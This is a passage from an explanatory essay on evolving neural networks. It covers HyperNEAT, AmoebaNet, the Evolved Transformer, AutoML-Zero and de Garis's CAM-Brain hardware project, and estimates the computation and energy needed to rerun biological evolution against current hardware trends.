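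Stanley later took up indirect encoding himself in HyperNEAT, which he developed with colleagues. The experimenter gives every unit of the large network a position in space, and NEAT evolves a second, much smaller network. The program feeds the coordinates of two units into the small network, uses the output as the weight of the connection between them, and repeats this for every pair. Suppose the small network evolves to compute 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the two units across the sheet. A unit's connection to the one directly opposite gets a weight of 1, its connection to that unit's neighbour gets 0.5, and its connection to the next one along gets 0.2. This rule sets all 100 million weights, and it would work unchanged on a sheet ten times as wide.

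The units in the small network can use functions such as bell curves and waves. A bell curve has the same value at equal distances on either side of its centre, which produces symmetry, and a wave produces repetition. Both patterns are common in animal bodies. Irregular patterns are hard to produce, because the small network needs extra structure to make one connection differ from all of its neighbours.

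HyperNEAT shows that a short description can specify an enormous network, as Kurzweil inferred from the size of the genome. But the genetic algorithm still has to find a description that works, and to score each one it has to build and run the whole network.

### Evolving the layout and training the weights

Gradient descent is a strong alternative to the genetic algorithm for setting weights. Risi and colleagues compared methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Gradient descent got 98.9% of unseen digits right and a simple genetic algorithm got 82.4%, though more sophisticated evolutionary methods reached 96% to 98%. The comparison rests on a single run of each method, but it suggests dividing the work. A genetic algorithm can generate the network's layout, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow, and gradient descent can set the weights. A candidate's fitness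 is then how well it performs after training, so the search takes a lot of computation because every candidate must be trained before it can be scored.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google used this approach to produce AmoebaNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The network was a stack of repeated modules, and evolution designed only the insides of two kinds of module. Each module had five steps. A step took two earlier results, applied an operation to each, and added the outputs together. The operations came from a short list that human designers already used. A mutation changed one operation or one connection.

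In each cycle, the program picked 25 networks at random from a population of 100, copied the most accurate one with a mutation, and trained the copy. It then deleted the oldest network rather than the least accurate. Training involves some luck, and the researchers suspected that a network that scored well by chance could otherwise stay for the whole search and leave too many descendants. Because every network is eventually deleted, a layout lasts only if its copies keep doing well when they are trained from scratch.

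One search trained 20,000 networks on 450 graphics processors over about seven days, which would have taken a single processor more than eight years. To save time, it used small networks and small pictures. The researchers then enlarged the best layout by hand and retrained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. The enlarged network was right a record 83.9% of the time and was the first evolved network to beat the best human designs on this test. The best hand-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%.

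Evolution accounts for only part of that figure, because the record-setting version was more than five times the size of the networks it beat. At a similar size, AmoebaNet scored 82.8%, while layouts from two other automatic methods scored 82.7% and 82.9%. Real and colleagues also compared evolution with reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposes layouts and learns from their scores, in a controlled experiment. Evolution improved faster early on, but both methods reached about the same final accuracy, and both did better than random search.

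*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied a similar method to language. Today's large language models are based on the Transformer, a layout that a team at Google designed by hand in 2017. The genome had 156 fields, enough to describe about 10¹¹⁵ different layouts, and fitness depended on how well a network learned to translate English into German. Fully training one Transformer took ten hours on one of Google's AI chips, which was too long to repeat for every candidate. Each candidate therefore got a short period of training, and only those that beat the average of earlier candidates got more. The main search used 270 chips and tried 15,000 candidates, of which more than 13,000 were dropped after the first period of training.

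The results depended heavily on the starting point. In smaller trial searches, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts text better. The original, human-designed Transformer scored 4.75. With the same method and a similar budget, searches that started from the Transformer reached 4.50 on average, but searches that started from random layouts reached only 5.23.

The improvement also shrank as networks grew. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, the Evolved Transformer was 0.7 points ahead of the original Transformer at 7 million weights and 0.2 ahead at about 220 million. A deeper version set a record of 29.8, above the previous best of 29.7. The savings were more useful at smaller sizes, where So and colleagues matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

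Two years later, gradient descent competed with evolution at choosing the layout too. *Differentiable* search puts all the options into one network, gives each an adjustable number for how much it counts, and trains these numbers along with the weights. According to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), such a search cost about $1,250 on eight graphics cards. The Evolved Transformer's search had cost up to $150,000 and needed about 874 times as many training steps. The cheaper method's layout did slightly better in three of four runs.

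### Evolving the learning rule

Gradient descent is itself a human invention, and evolution can search for learning rules too. A simple rule might change each weight by

k₁ × input × right answer + k₂ × input × output,

where the genome holds k₁ and k₂. If evolution arrives at k₁ = 1 and k₂ = −1, the change is the input times the error. For one weight of 3, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10, that is 2 × (10 − 6) = 8, which is an increase, just as gradient descent would require. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, trace such experiments back to 1991, when Chalmers, long before his essay on the singularity, evolved learning rules as sets of coefficients. In 1994 Samy Bengio and colleagues evolved a rule as a formula, for a network of four neurons.

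AutoML-Zero was much more ambitious because it did not assume a network or a slope. Each candidate was a program with three parts, all initially empty: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the right answer. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, most of which people learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

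Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relationship and the space was narrowed to make this easier, only about one random program in ten million was good enough. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. The researchers then used data generated by small neural networks. With data from only one network, evolution copied that network's weights into the code. Copying no longer worked with data from a hundred networks, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with the code for backpropagation. The result is remarkable, although the researchers had limited the available operations to those that such a network needs and fixed the program's length in advance.

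They lifted those restrictions for the main experiment, which searched for programs that could tell two kinds of object apart in small pictures. The search ran for five days on 10,000 processes, each able to test at least 2,000 programs a second, so it could have covered more than eight trillion programs. The best one scored 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. It had also evolved several techniques that people already used, such as adding noise to the input.

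The evolved program beat a simple kind of network that dates from the 1980s, not the best image classifiers of 2020. Real and colleagues note that their instructions could not express some of the techniques those classifiers relied on. Sometimes a formula in an evolved program happened to give a good value on the training tasks but not on new ones, and after the search a person had to find it and replace it with an adjustable number. AutoML-Zero needed much less human design than AmoebaNet or the Evolved Transformer, but it produced something much simpler.

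None of these three projects fully fits the definition of a genetic algorithm, because none of their main results came from recombination. AmoebaNet and the Evolved Transformer used only selection and mutation. The AutoML-Zero team tried crossover in preliminary tests and found that it did not help. These results fit poorly with Holland's theory of building blocks, but they are not evidence against evolutionary search in general.

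### Work in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use crossover. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) describes a search that crosses and mutates Transformer layouts, trains each child's weights with gradient descent, and scores the child on several measures. The search archives the layouts that no other layout beats overall.

The textbook by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen brings together several decades of this work. A free edition went online in November 2025, and The Book Company, a bookseller, lists the printed edition for release on 6 October 2026. The preface recommends neuroevolution for problems where rewards are rare or the goal is hard to define, and acknowledges that the field has had less attention than large language models. On the website of Cognizant, a technology company, Miikkulainen argues that intelligence has to keep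 exploring and changing with its surroundings, and that evolution can provide this.

The book describes a role for small evolved networks even where gradient descent works well. Such networks can run on cheap hardware, and people can sometimes work out what each part does. Neuroevolution is also used to study biology. Miikkulainen wrote about this in *Science* in 2025, and the book's last chapter covers topics such as why brains have separate modules and how language might have evolved.

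The chapter on generative AI covers evolving instructions for a language model, evolving ways to merge several trained models into one, and using a language model to write the mutations. In each case, the search starts with models that gradient descent has already trained.

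## What happened when the combination was built in special hardware?

The most literal attempt to combine genetic algorithms, neural networks and fast hardware was the CAM-Brain project, which Kurzweil mentioned in 1999. Hugo de Garis started it in 1993 at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, and aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. A genetic algorithm would design the neural networks, without gradient descent, and specially built hardware would run the search.

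De Garis had evolved networks for his doctorate, beginning with one that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then simulated a four-legged animal called Lizzy, with a separate network, or module, for each behaviour: walking straight, turning left, turning right, pecking at food and mating. Other modules detected prey, mates and predators. De Garis recalled in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996) that almost every network he tried to evolve had worked. But each new module slowed his Macintosh, and more than about a dozen made the simulation unusable.

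He concluded from this that, in general, evolution needs only a score for each candidate, so the candidates' internal complexity doesn't matter as long as the scores keep rising. People might therefore be able to build a brain that none of them could design or understand. He was right that a genetic algorithm needs only scores, but his principle depends on the assumption that they will keep rising.

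### Growing a circuit

"CAM" stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each clock tick, and each cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. In de Garis's first, two-dimensional version, one rule changed a cell from state 1 to state 5 if its neighbours were in states 2, 2, 2 and 5, which moved a signal one cell to the right. He wrote 11,000 such rules by hand and expected a three-dimensional version to need about 150,000.

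Nobody could build that many rules into a chip, so the group switched to a much simpler model. It uses a cube of cells, 24 along each edge, or 13,824 in all. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe how the machine turns a genome into a working circuit:

1. The cube has a fixed set of positions where a neuron can go. For each position, one binary digit in the genome determines whether a neuron is there.
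2. Every cell also has six digits, one for each face. At the first tick, a 1 on a neuron's face turns the neighbouring cell into the start of an axon, which carries signals away from the neuron. A 0 turns it into the start of a dendrite, which brings signals in.
3. At each later tick, a blank cell next to a growing branch joins the branch if the digit on the touching face is 1. After several hundred ticks, the branches have filled the space.
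4. The machine then sends pulses into the circuit. They travel along axons, cross into dendrites where the two meet, and arrive at neurons. Each pulse adds 1 to the neuron's counter or subtracts 1, depending on another digit in the genome. When the count passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron sends out a pulse of its own and the counter returns to zero.
5. The machine converts the output pulses into a smooth curve and measures how far it is from a target curve that a person has supplied.
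6. An ordinary computer selects the best circuits, and the chips recombine and mutate their genomes to produce the next generation.

With 1,152 possible neuron positions, the genome needs 1,152 digits to place the neurons, 82,944 for the faces of all the cells, and 6,912 to set whether pulses add or subtract. The total, 91,008, matches the length the project reported. The circuit grows, as Holland thought an evolved intelligence would have to, but from a very long set of instructions. A cube with twice as many cells would need a genome twice as long, whereas HyperNEAT's short rule can fill a network of any size.

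### How fast it was

The largest runs tested 60,000 circuits for up to 1,000 ticks each, or about 829 billion cell updates per run. The group's earlier machine, the CAM-8 from MIT, made 200 million updates a second, so a run that size took 69 minutes. At that rate, a brain of 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days.

Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, in Colorado, built a faster one, the CAM-Brain Machine. It spread the cube over 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can rewire by loading new settings. As de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) explain in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, all 13,824 cells updated together, up to 11 million times a second, or about 150 billion cell updates a second. In the reports, a module usually takes about a second to evolve. That fits a run of 10,000 circuits, but the largest runs would have taken five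 or six seconds.

The reported size of the brain grew while the machine was under development. In a text from December 1998, de Garis and colleagues gave a maximum of 32,768 modules and 37.7 million neurons, often rounded to 40 million. By November 1999, *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) gave 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons, with a top speed of 131 billion cell updates a second. Later reports round these to 65,000 and 75 million. A profile on Goertzel's website, *Hugo de Garis*, mentions a Guinness record for the world's largest artificial brain.

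These totals are capacities, calculated by multiplying the most neurons a module could hold by the number of modules that would fit in memory. Nobody had evolved 64,640 modules. A brain that size would also have been slow, because the chips could hold only one module at a time. The machine had to load each in turn, run it briefly and save its output. At 131 billion updates a second, each module would get about 147 ticks a second. The group estimated that controlling a robot required at least 500. The machine could have reached that rate with at most about 19,000 modules.

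### What evolution did not design

Evolution worked only inside a single module. For every module, a person had to decide what it should do, choose its inputs, write its target output, and specify which other modules it would connect to. The group estimated that this would take half an hour of thought per module. For 64,640 modules, that is about 32,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. The machine would need less than five days to evolve them all, at six seconds each. De Garis and colleagues predicted that human creativity would become the bottleneck.

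Sean McLennan, a student who reviewed the project in *Building Artificial Brains* (1999), found it odd that the group thought one module of a thousand neurons was too complex for people to design, yet expected people to design the architecture that joined 32,000 such modules. De Garis had suggested in 1996 that evolution might find the connections between modules too. Buller and colleagues also thought that whole robots could evolve, since the genomes of a robot's modules together make up a genome for the robot.

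Either would have been a much better test of whether evolutionary search can find a generally intelligent network, but would have lost most of the machine's speed, because the only way to score a complete brain is to watch what it does. If each candidate controlled a robot for just one minute, testing 60,000 of them would take six weeks. Somebody would also have had to write a fitness function for the whole animal's behaviour, which is far harder than drawing a target curve.

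### What the modules could do

The modules the group described in most detail came from software simulations run before the machine was ready. One of the first computed XOR, the small test from the previous section. With a population of only 15, it took about 20 generations to score 240 out of 256, and it lost most of the remaining points because signals took time to cross the cube.

Another module was a timer that stayed off for 30 ticks, on for 20 and off for 20. It reached a perfect score after about 150 generations, or 50 when the group used more neurons. A timer with a longer pattern, which had two "on" periods, reached 95.7%. De Garis and colleagues were surprised that such long genomes evolved so quickly, and suggested that there might be so many acceptable solutions that the search soon found one. That explanation is plausible for a timer, but it gives no reason to expect the same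 for harder tasks.

The group was proudest of a line detector, which it compared to cells in a cat's visual system that respond to lines moving in a particular direction. In one test, a horizontal line moved down a grid of 144 inputs. In the other, 12 random inputs fired at each tick. The module produced 35 more pulses for the line than for the random dots. But it never had to tell one direction from another, so any difference between a line and scattered dots would have been enough to produce this result. The group admitted it had no idea how the circuit worked.

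Buller and colleagues evolved a memory unit that switched on after four pulses in a row at one input and off after four at another. It was their most convincing module because it passed all 32 tests that the search had not used, which showed that the circuit had not just memorised its training examples.

The chips let the group test candidates faster, but fitting the model into them meant reducing each signal to a single binary digit, which limited what each candidate could do. De Garis's doctoral networks had used signals of eight to ten digits and had evolved remarkably well, and he acknowledged that the simpler signals might have made evolution less effective.

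Buller and colleagues acknowledged that networks trained by backpropagation could already read handwriting, drive cars and make medical diagnoses, while theirs could turn a frequency into a delay or store one binary digit. They answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also compared badly with a train. They were optimistic because users could keep adding modules and whole systems could evolve. However, the Wrights had flown a complete aeroplane, whereas nobody had yet shown that thousands of evolved modules would work together.

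### The kitten and the end of the project

The brain was supposed to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten about 25 centimetres long with 23 motors, a camera and microphones. The group chose a kitten partly because it hoped media attention would bring more funding. *The latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, an online post from late 1997, quotes a plan to finish it by April 1999. In early 2000 de Garis and Korkin still expected it to be running around the lab in about two years.

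When McLennan wrote in March 1999, the kitten existed only as a design and a simulation. Testing tens of thousands of candidates would have been far too slow on a real robot, and it was too slow even in the full simulation. The group therefore evolved movements on a simplified model made of blocks and set the starting values by hand. The model learned to walk, veer left, bow and stretch. There seems to be no record that anyone built the physical kitten or controlled it with the machine.

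Research on the hardware began in December 1999. De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, two months later. De Garis, Buller and colleagues reported some of the first results from the machine in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (2001). They stressed that single modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them, and people would still connect the modules by hand.

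De Garis gave his side of how the project ended in a text that the writer Damien Broderick reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002). Starlab had bought a machine for half a million dollars. The machine often cut off the building's power until the laboratory moved to better premises, where it worked properly. But Starlab had not paid the full price, and the supplier switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. Only four such machines existed. He thought the three in Japan and Europe were probably unused, and the supplier had the fourth in the United States.

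If this account is right, the project ended for financial reasons rather than because the modules had failed to evolve. Nobody properly tested its central idea, that thousands of modules could act as one brain.

### Evolvable hardware afterwards

De Garis called his approach evolvable hardware, meaning that a genetic algorithm configures the chips directly. The approach depended heavily on one family of chips made by Xilinx. These chips could accept random settings without damage, and a user could change a small part of a circuit without reloading the rest. Xilinx had stopped making them by 2000, and its newer chips were harder to change in small pieces.

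By 2002 de Garis was predicting that quantum computers would largely replace evolutionary search, because they could score every possible genome at once. But a quantum computer cannot read out all those scores. The best general quantum search takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates, which is far too many for genomes of 91,008 digits.

De Garis soon returned to evolving modules on ordinary commercial chips. *Building a cheaper artificial brain* (De Garis, Ce and Batty, 2005) reported that the cost had fallen from $500,000 to about $3,000. He then led a project in China, planned for 2008 to 2011. *The China-Brain Project* (De Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) proposed a brain of 10,000 to 50,000 evolved modules, with people again designing the connections. De Garis retired in late 2010. Cheaper hardware had made modules easier to evolve, but people still had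 to decide what each one was for.

### Artilects

De Garis is better known for his forecast of "artilects", godlike artificial intellects that he expected to become possible between 2050 and 2100. He predicted that a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who want to prevent it, would kill billions of people. He based his forecast of artilects on physics. If engineers could store one bit on each atom and switch it in a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), a computer the size of an asteroid might perform 10⁵⁵ switches a second, compared with his estimate of 10¹⁶ for the human brain.

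This argument doesn't depend on what the modules could do, so the project's failure to produce a brain doesn't refute it. The modules don't support it either, since a machine with that much power would still need a design. The project gives some reason to distrust de Garis's dates, because the machine's maximum capacity was less than a tenth of the billion neurons he had promised, and the kitten was not ready by any of its deadlines.

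He was also more cautious about intelligence than about hardware. In the profile on Goertzel's website, he said "Real AI" was "still many decades away" because nobody knew what an idea was or how the brain stored memories. He thought people would first have to scan the brain and analyse the results, so by 2001 he, like Kurzweil, was relying on advances in neuroscience. In 1996 he had argued that evolution could build a brain without anyone understanding it.

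## How much computation would repeating evolution take, and can hardware supply it?

De Garis believed early on that evolution can build a brain nobody understands. The one precedent for this is the human brain. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) considered how much we can infer about computers from that precedent, and estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution.

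### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Moravec compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers argued along the same lines that people can probably do what blind evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reasoning could support either of two conclusions. The weaker one is that intelligence can't be extremely difficult to design, so engineers will probably manage it by some method or other. The stronger one, that genetic algorithms will manage it, needs an argument with a premise about hardware:

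1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes, which means that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to do as much searching as natural selection did, in a time that people can wait for.
4. So before long, genetic algorithms will produce systems with human-level intelligence.

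Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. This version matters for the claim that evolutionary search can find generally intelligent networks, since engineers could succeed by gradient descent alone. The argument about engineers also requires confidence in their ingenuity, which must be based on evidence other than evolution, and anyone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

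### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived in the history of the Earth, which is one measure of how much searching natural selection did. Most of those creatures were microbes without neurons, and programmers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell because computers run on electricity. Scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and the obvious way to score a brain is to simulate it, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of creatures.

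About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so they had less than a ten-millionth of this total.

The count is deliberately high, because most small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom also assumed these 10²⁵ neurons had been active for a billion years, although nervous systems are younger than that and insects are only about 400 million years old.

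To repeat a billion years in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life. It must therefore simulate 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ seconds of neuron activity every second. The required speed depends on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The figures below use the computing requirements that Shulman and Bostrom give, rounded to powers of ten. The last column is the speed multiplied by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

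| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 10³ | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 10⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Electrical behaviour in each part of the neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

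The paper gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range is right, but the bottom should be 10³⁴. At 10³¹, each neuron would get one operation every seventeen minutes. The paper doesn't show the multiplication, but counting the saving from abstract models twice would produce 10³¹.

The mistake makes little difference to Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that the computation was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would have taken about 100 years, 10³⁴ about 120 and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

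### Cotra's estimate

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made another estimate as part of a forecast of "transformative" AI, which would enormously speed up the world's economic growth. She looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much computation training such a system would take. One of them, the "evolution anchor", is all the computation done in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

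Nervous systems go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra guessed that the average ancestor over that time was tiny, something like a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ were alive at once. She put a nematode's nervous system at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together the worms would perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, so the total is

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹. The agreement is partly luck. Both estimates put the world's brains at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom's assumes many insect neurons that each do very little computation, while Cotra's assumes fewer neurons that each do more. Cotra's nematode has about 300 neurons, so each performs about 30 FLOP/s. If the 10²⁴ insect neurons each did as much, the insects would perform about three times as much computation as the nematodes, and the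 total would rise about fourfold. Cotra's total is still a useful reference point, but it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

She says that she spent less time on this anchor than on the others and that it might be too low. It leaves out the evolution of whatever came before neurons. For the earliest animals, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the few neurons they had.

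Neither figure includes the computation needed to simulate the world outside the brain. Natural selection already had a physical environment, but a programmer has to simulate one, and doing so accurately down to the smallest particles would be infeasible. Robots could use the real world instead, but evolution could then run only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that important developments might take millions of years. They think such accuracy is probably unnecessary, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but programmers would then have to solve part of the problem by designing the environment.

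### How much could clever search save?

A programmer wouldn't have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Natural selection favors intelligence only when it helps with survival and reproduction. A bigger brain takes more energy and longer to mature, so it may not be worth having, especially where danger kills most animals before they can use what they learn. Much of the selection on Earth acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that have always been fatal also keep appearing. A programmer could reward intelligence directly, set tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and stop testing a candidate long before the end of a natural lifetime.

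Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements could cut the required computation by many orders of magnitude, but they can't tell whether by 5, 10 or 25. Cutting 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶, which is still far beyond any computer. Cutting it by 10 leaves 10³¹, and cutting it by 25 leaves 10¹⁶, which the K computer could do in one second.

One reason for the uncertainty is that the savings are not independent. Cotra suggests that natural populations were much larger than they needed to be, because their size depended on food and space rather than on search efficiency. But if the next advance needs a mutation that occurs once in 10¹⁵ births, a population a thousand times smaller will wait about a thousand times as many generations for it, so the program will test about as many candidates. Smaller populations save computation only if useful mutations are common enough that natural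 populations had far more of them than they could use. Nobody knows how common they were at each stage of brain evolution.

Experiments don't settle the matter either. NEAT used 1.4 orders of magnitude less computation than Gruau's method to balance two poles, but that compares two computer programs on a small task. Measuring the saving over natural evolution would require evolving general intelligence artificially and seeing how much computation it took, which nobody has done.

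Cotra uses evidence from trained networks to argue that evolution's total computation is probably more than enough. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. On her figures, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second, so it ought to produce nothing cleverer than the first jellyfish-like animals. She gave about a 90% chance that evolution's total, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, though she thought 75% was also defensible. AlphaStar's success is good evidence that some of the skills that brains evolved can be produced with much less computation than evolution used. But AlphaStar learned mainly by gradient descent, so its success is weak evidence that a genetic algorithm could produce those skills with as little computation.

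### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil forecast when hardware would match a single brain, a far lower target than repeating evolution. In his 1999 book he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives a lower figure of 10¹⁶ for the same year and adds that $1,000 would buy a machine a thousand times as powerful as the brain by 2030.

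Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, calculates that by the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² "bit-operations" a second, where an 8-bit calculation counts as eight. So $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit calculations a second, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil had forecast for 2020. This comparison favours Kurzweil, because it uses the chips' theoretical top speed and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Even Google's cheapest chips, at Google's own cost, gave about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about one forty-fourth of his forecast.

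Performance per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year. If that continues, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second around the end of 2037, about seventeen years later than predicted. For the 2030 prediction to come true, performance per dollar would have to grow more than 50,000-fold in about five years.

An error of two orders of magnitude is large for a forecast of what a home computer can do, but it hardly affects the argument from evolution. A large enough budget already buys far more computing power than one brain has. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the site's top speed is about 3 × 10²¹ operations a second,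 or 150,000 times Kurzweil's estimate for one brain. At this speed, 10⁴¹ operations would take about a trillion years.

### How long would it take to close the gap?

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, a language model from 2025. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their biggest models, but informal estimates for the biggest 2026 models are a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's total is more than 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train Grok 4.

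In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows tenfold every two and a half years. The table shows how long training runs would have to grow at that rate, starting from the size of Grok 4's, to match evolution with each of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom mention. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP would shorten each wait by less than a year.

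| Saving from clever search | Starting from 10⁴¹ FLOP | Starting from 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 years | 62 years |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 23 years | 50 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 11 years | 37 years |
| 25 orders of magnitude | Already affordable | Already affordable |

Even without any saving, 36 years is much less than the century or more that Shulman and Bostrom expected in 2012. But the current growth in computing power comes mostly from buying more chips. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending has to grow about 1.68-fold. Epoch AI counts about $60 billion of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At 68% growth a year, annual spending on chips would exceed today's world economic output within about twelve years.

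If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the estimate of 36 years would rise to 83, and the estimate of 11 years, which assumes a saving of ten orders of magnitude, would rise to 25. The actual time would probably fall between the estimates with and without spending growth, as long as chips keep improving at that rate.

Computation in the largest language-model training runs has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI. Developers did this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips, but no run can use more chips than exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s around the end of 2025. Running at top speed for a year, these could do about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,500 times the Grok 4 run. If runs kept growing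 fivefold a year and the supply of chips 2.5-fold, then after about eleven years a single run would need every AI chip in the world for a full year. From then on, runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### The energy bill

Epoch AI reports that the largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt. Dividing Colossus 2's top speed of 3 × 10²¹ operations a second by a gigawatt gives about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ operations would take about 3 × 10²⁸ joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year in total, so it would take more than 50 million years to use that much. The Earth receives the same amount from sunlight in about 6,000 years.

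Hardware can become more efficient, but probably only up to a limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each operation erased only one bit, 10⁴¹ operations would take 3 × 10²⁰ joules, or half a year of the world's energy use. Ordinary chips erase many bits in a single multiplication. At 100 bits per operation, the total would be about 50 years of the world's energy use.

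On Cotra's figures, physics doesn't rule out rerunning evolution, but doing so would take an almost perfect computer and a large part of the world's energy. Today's chips use about a hundred million times as much energy per operation as Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Removing all of that waste would provide only eight of the fourteen orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the rest would have to come from using more energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one. At the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, even a computer that used only the one-bit minimum per operation would need the Sun's entire output for more than six hours.

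Better search cuts the energy needed as drastically as it cuts the waiting time. If it saved ten orders of magnitude, the job would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules at today's efficiency, roughly what a hundred gigawatt data centres use in a year. Such a project would be very expensive but conceivable. With a saving of only five orders, the job would still take more than 500 years of the world's energy use. More hardware alone is therefore not enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which needs a large saving from better search or a large improvement in chips, and probably both.

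### Every evolved observer finds that evolution succeeded

All these estimates assume that one run of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom question whether anyone could know that. There might be a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, so that most planets with life eventually produce it, or workable designs might be so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever does. In both cases, everyone who evolves to look back will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only cases that produced observers can be observed.

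If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, a programmer should expect to run about a million simulations before one of them works, which raises the computation required from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. If the figure is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no reduction in computation that anyone has suggested would be enough.

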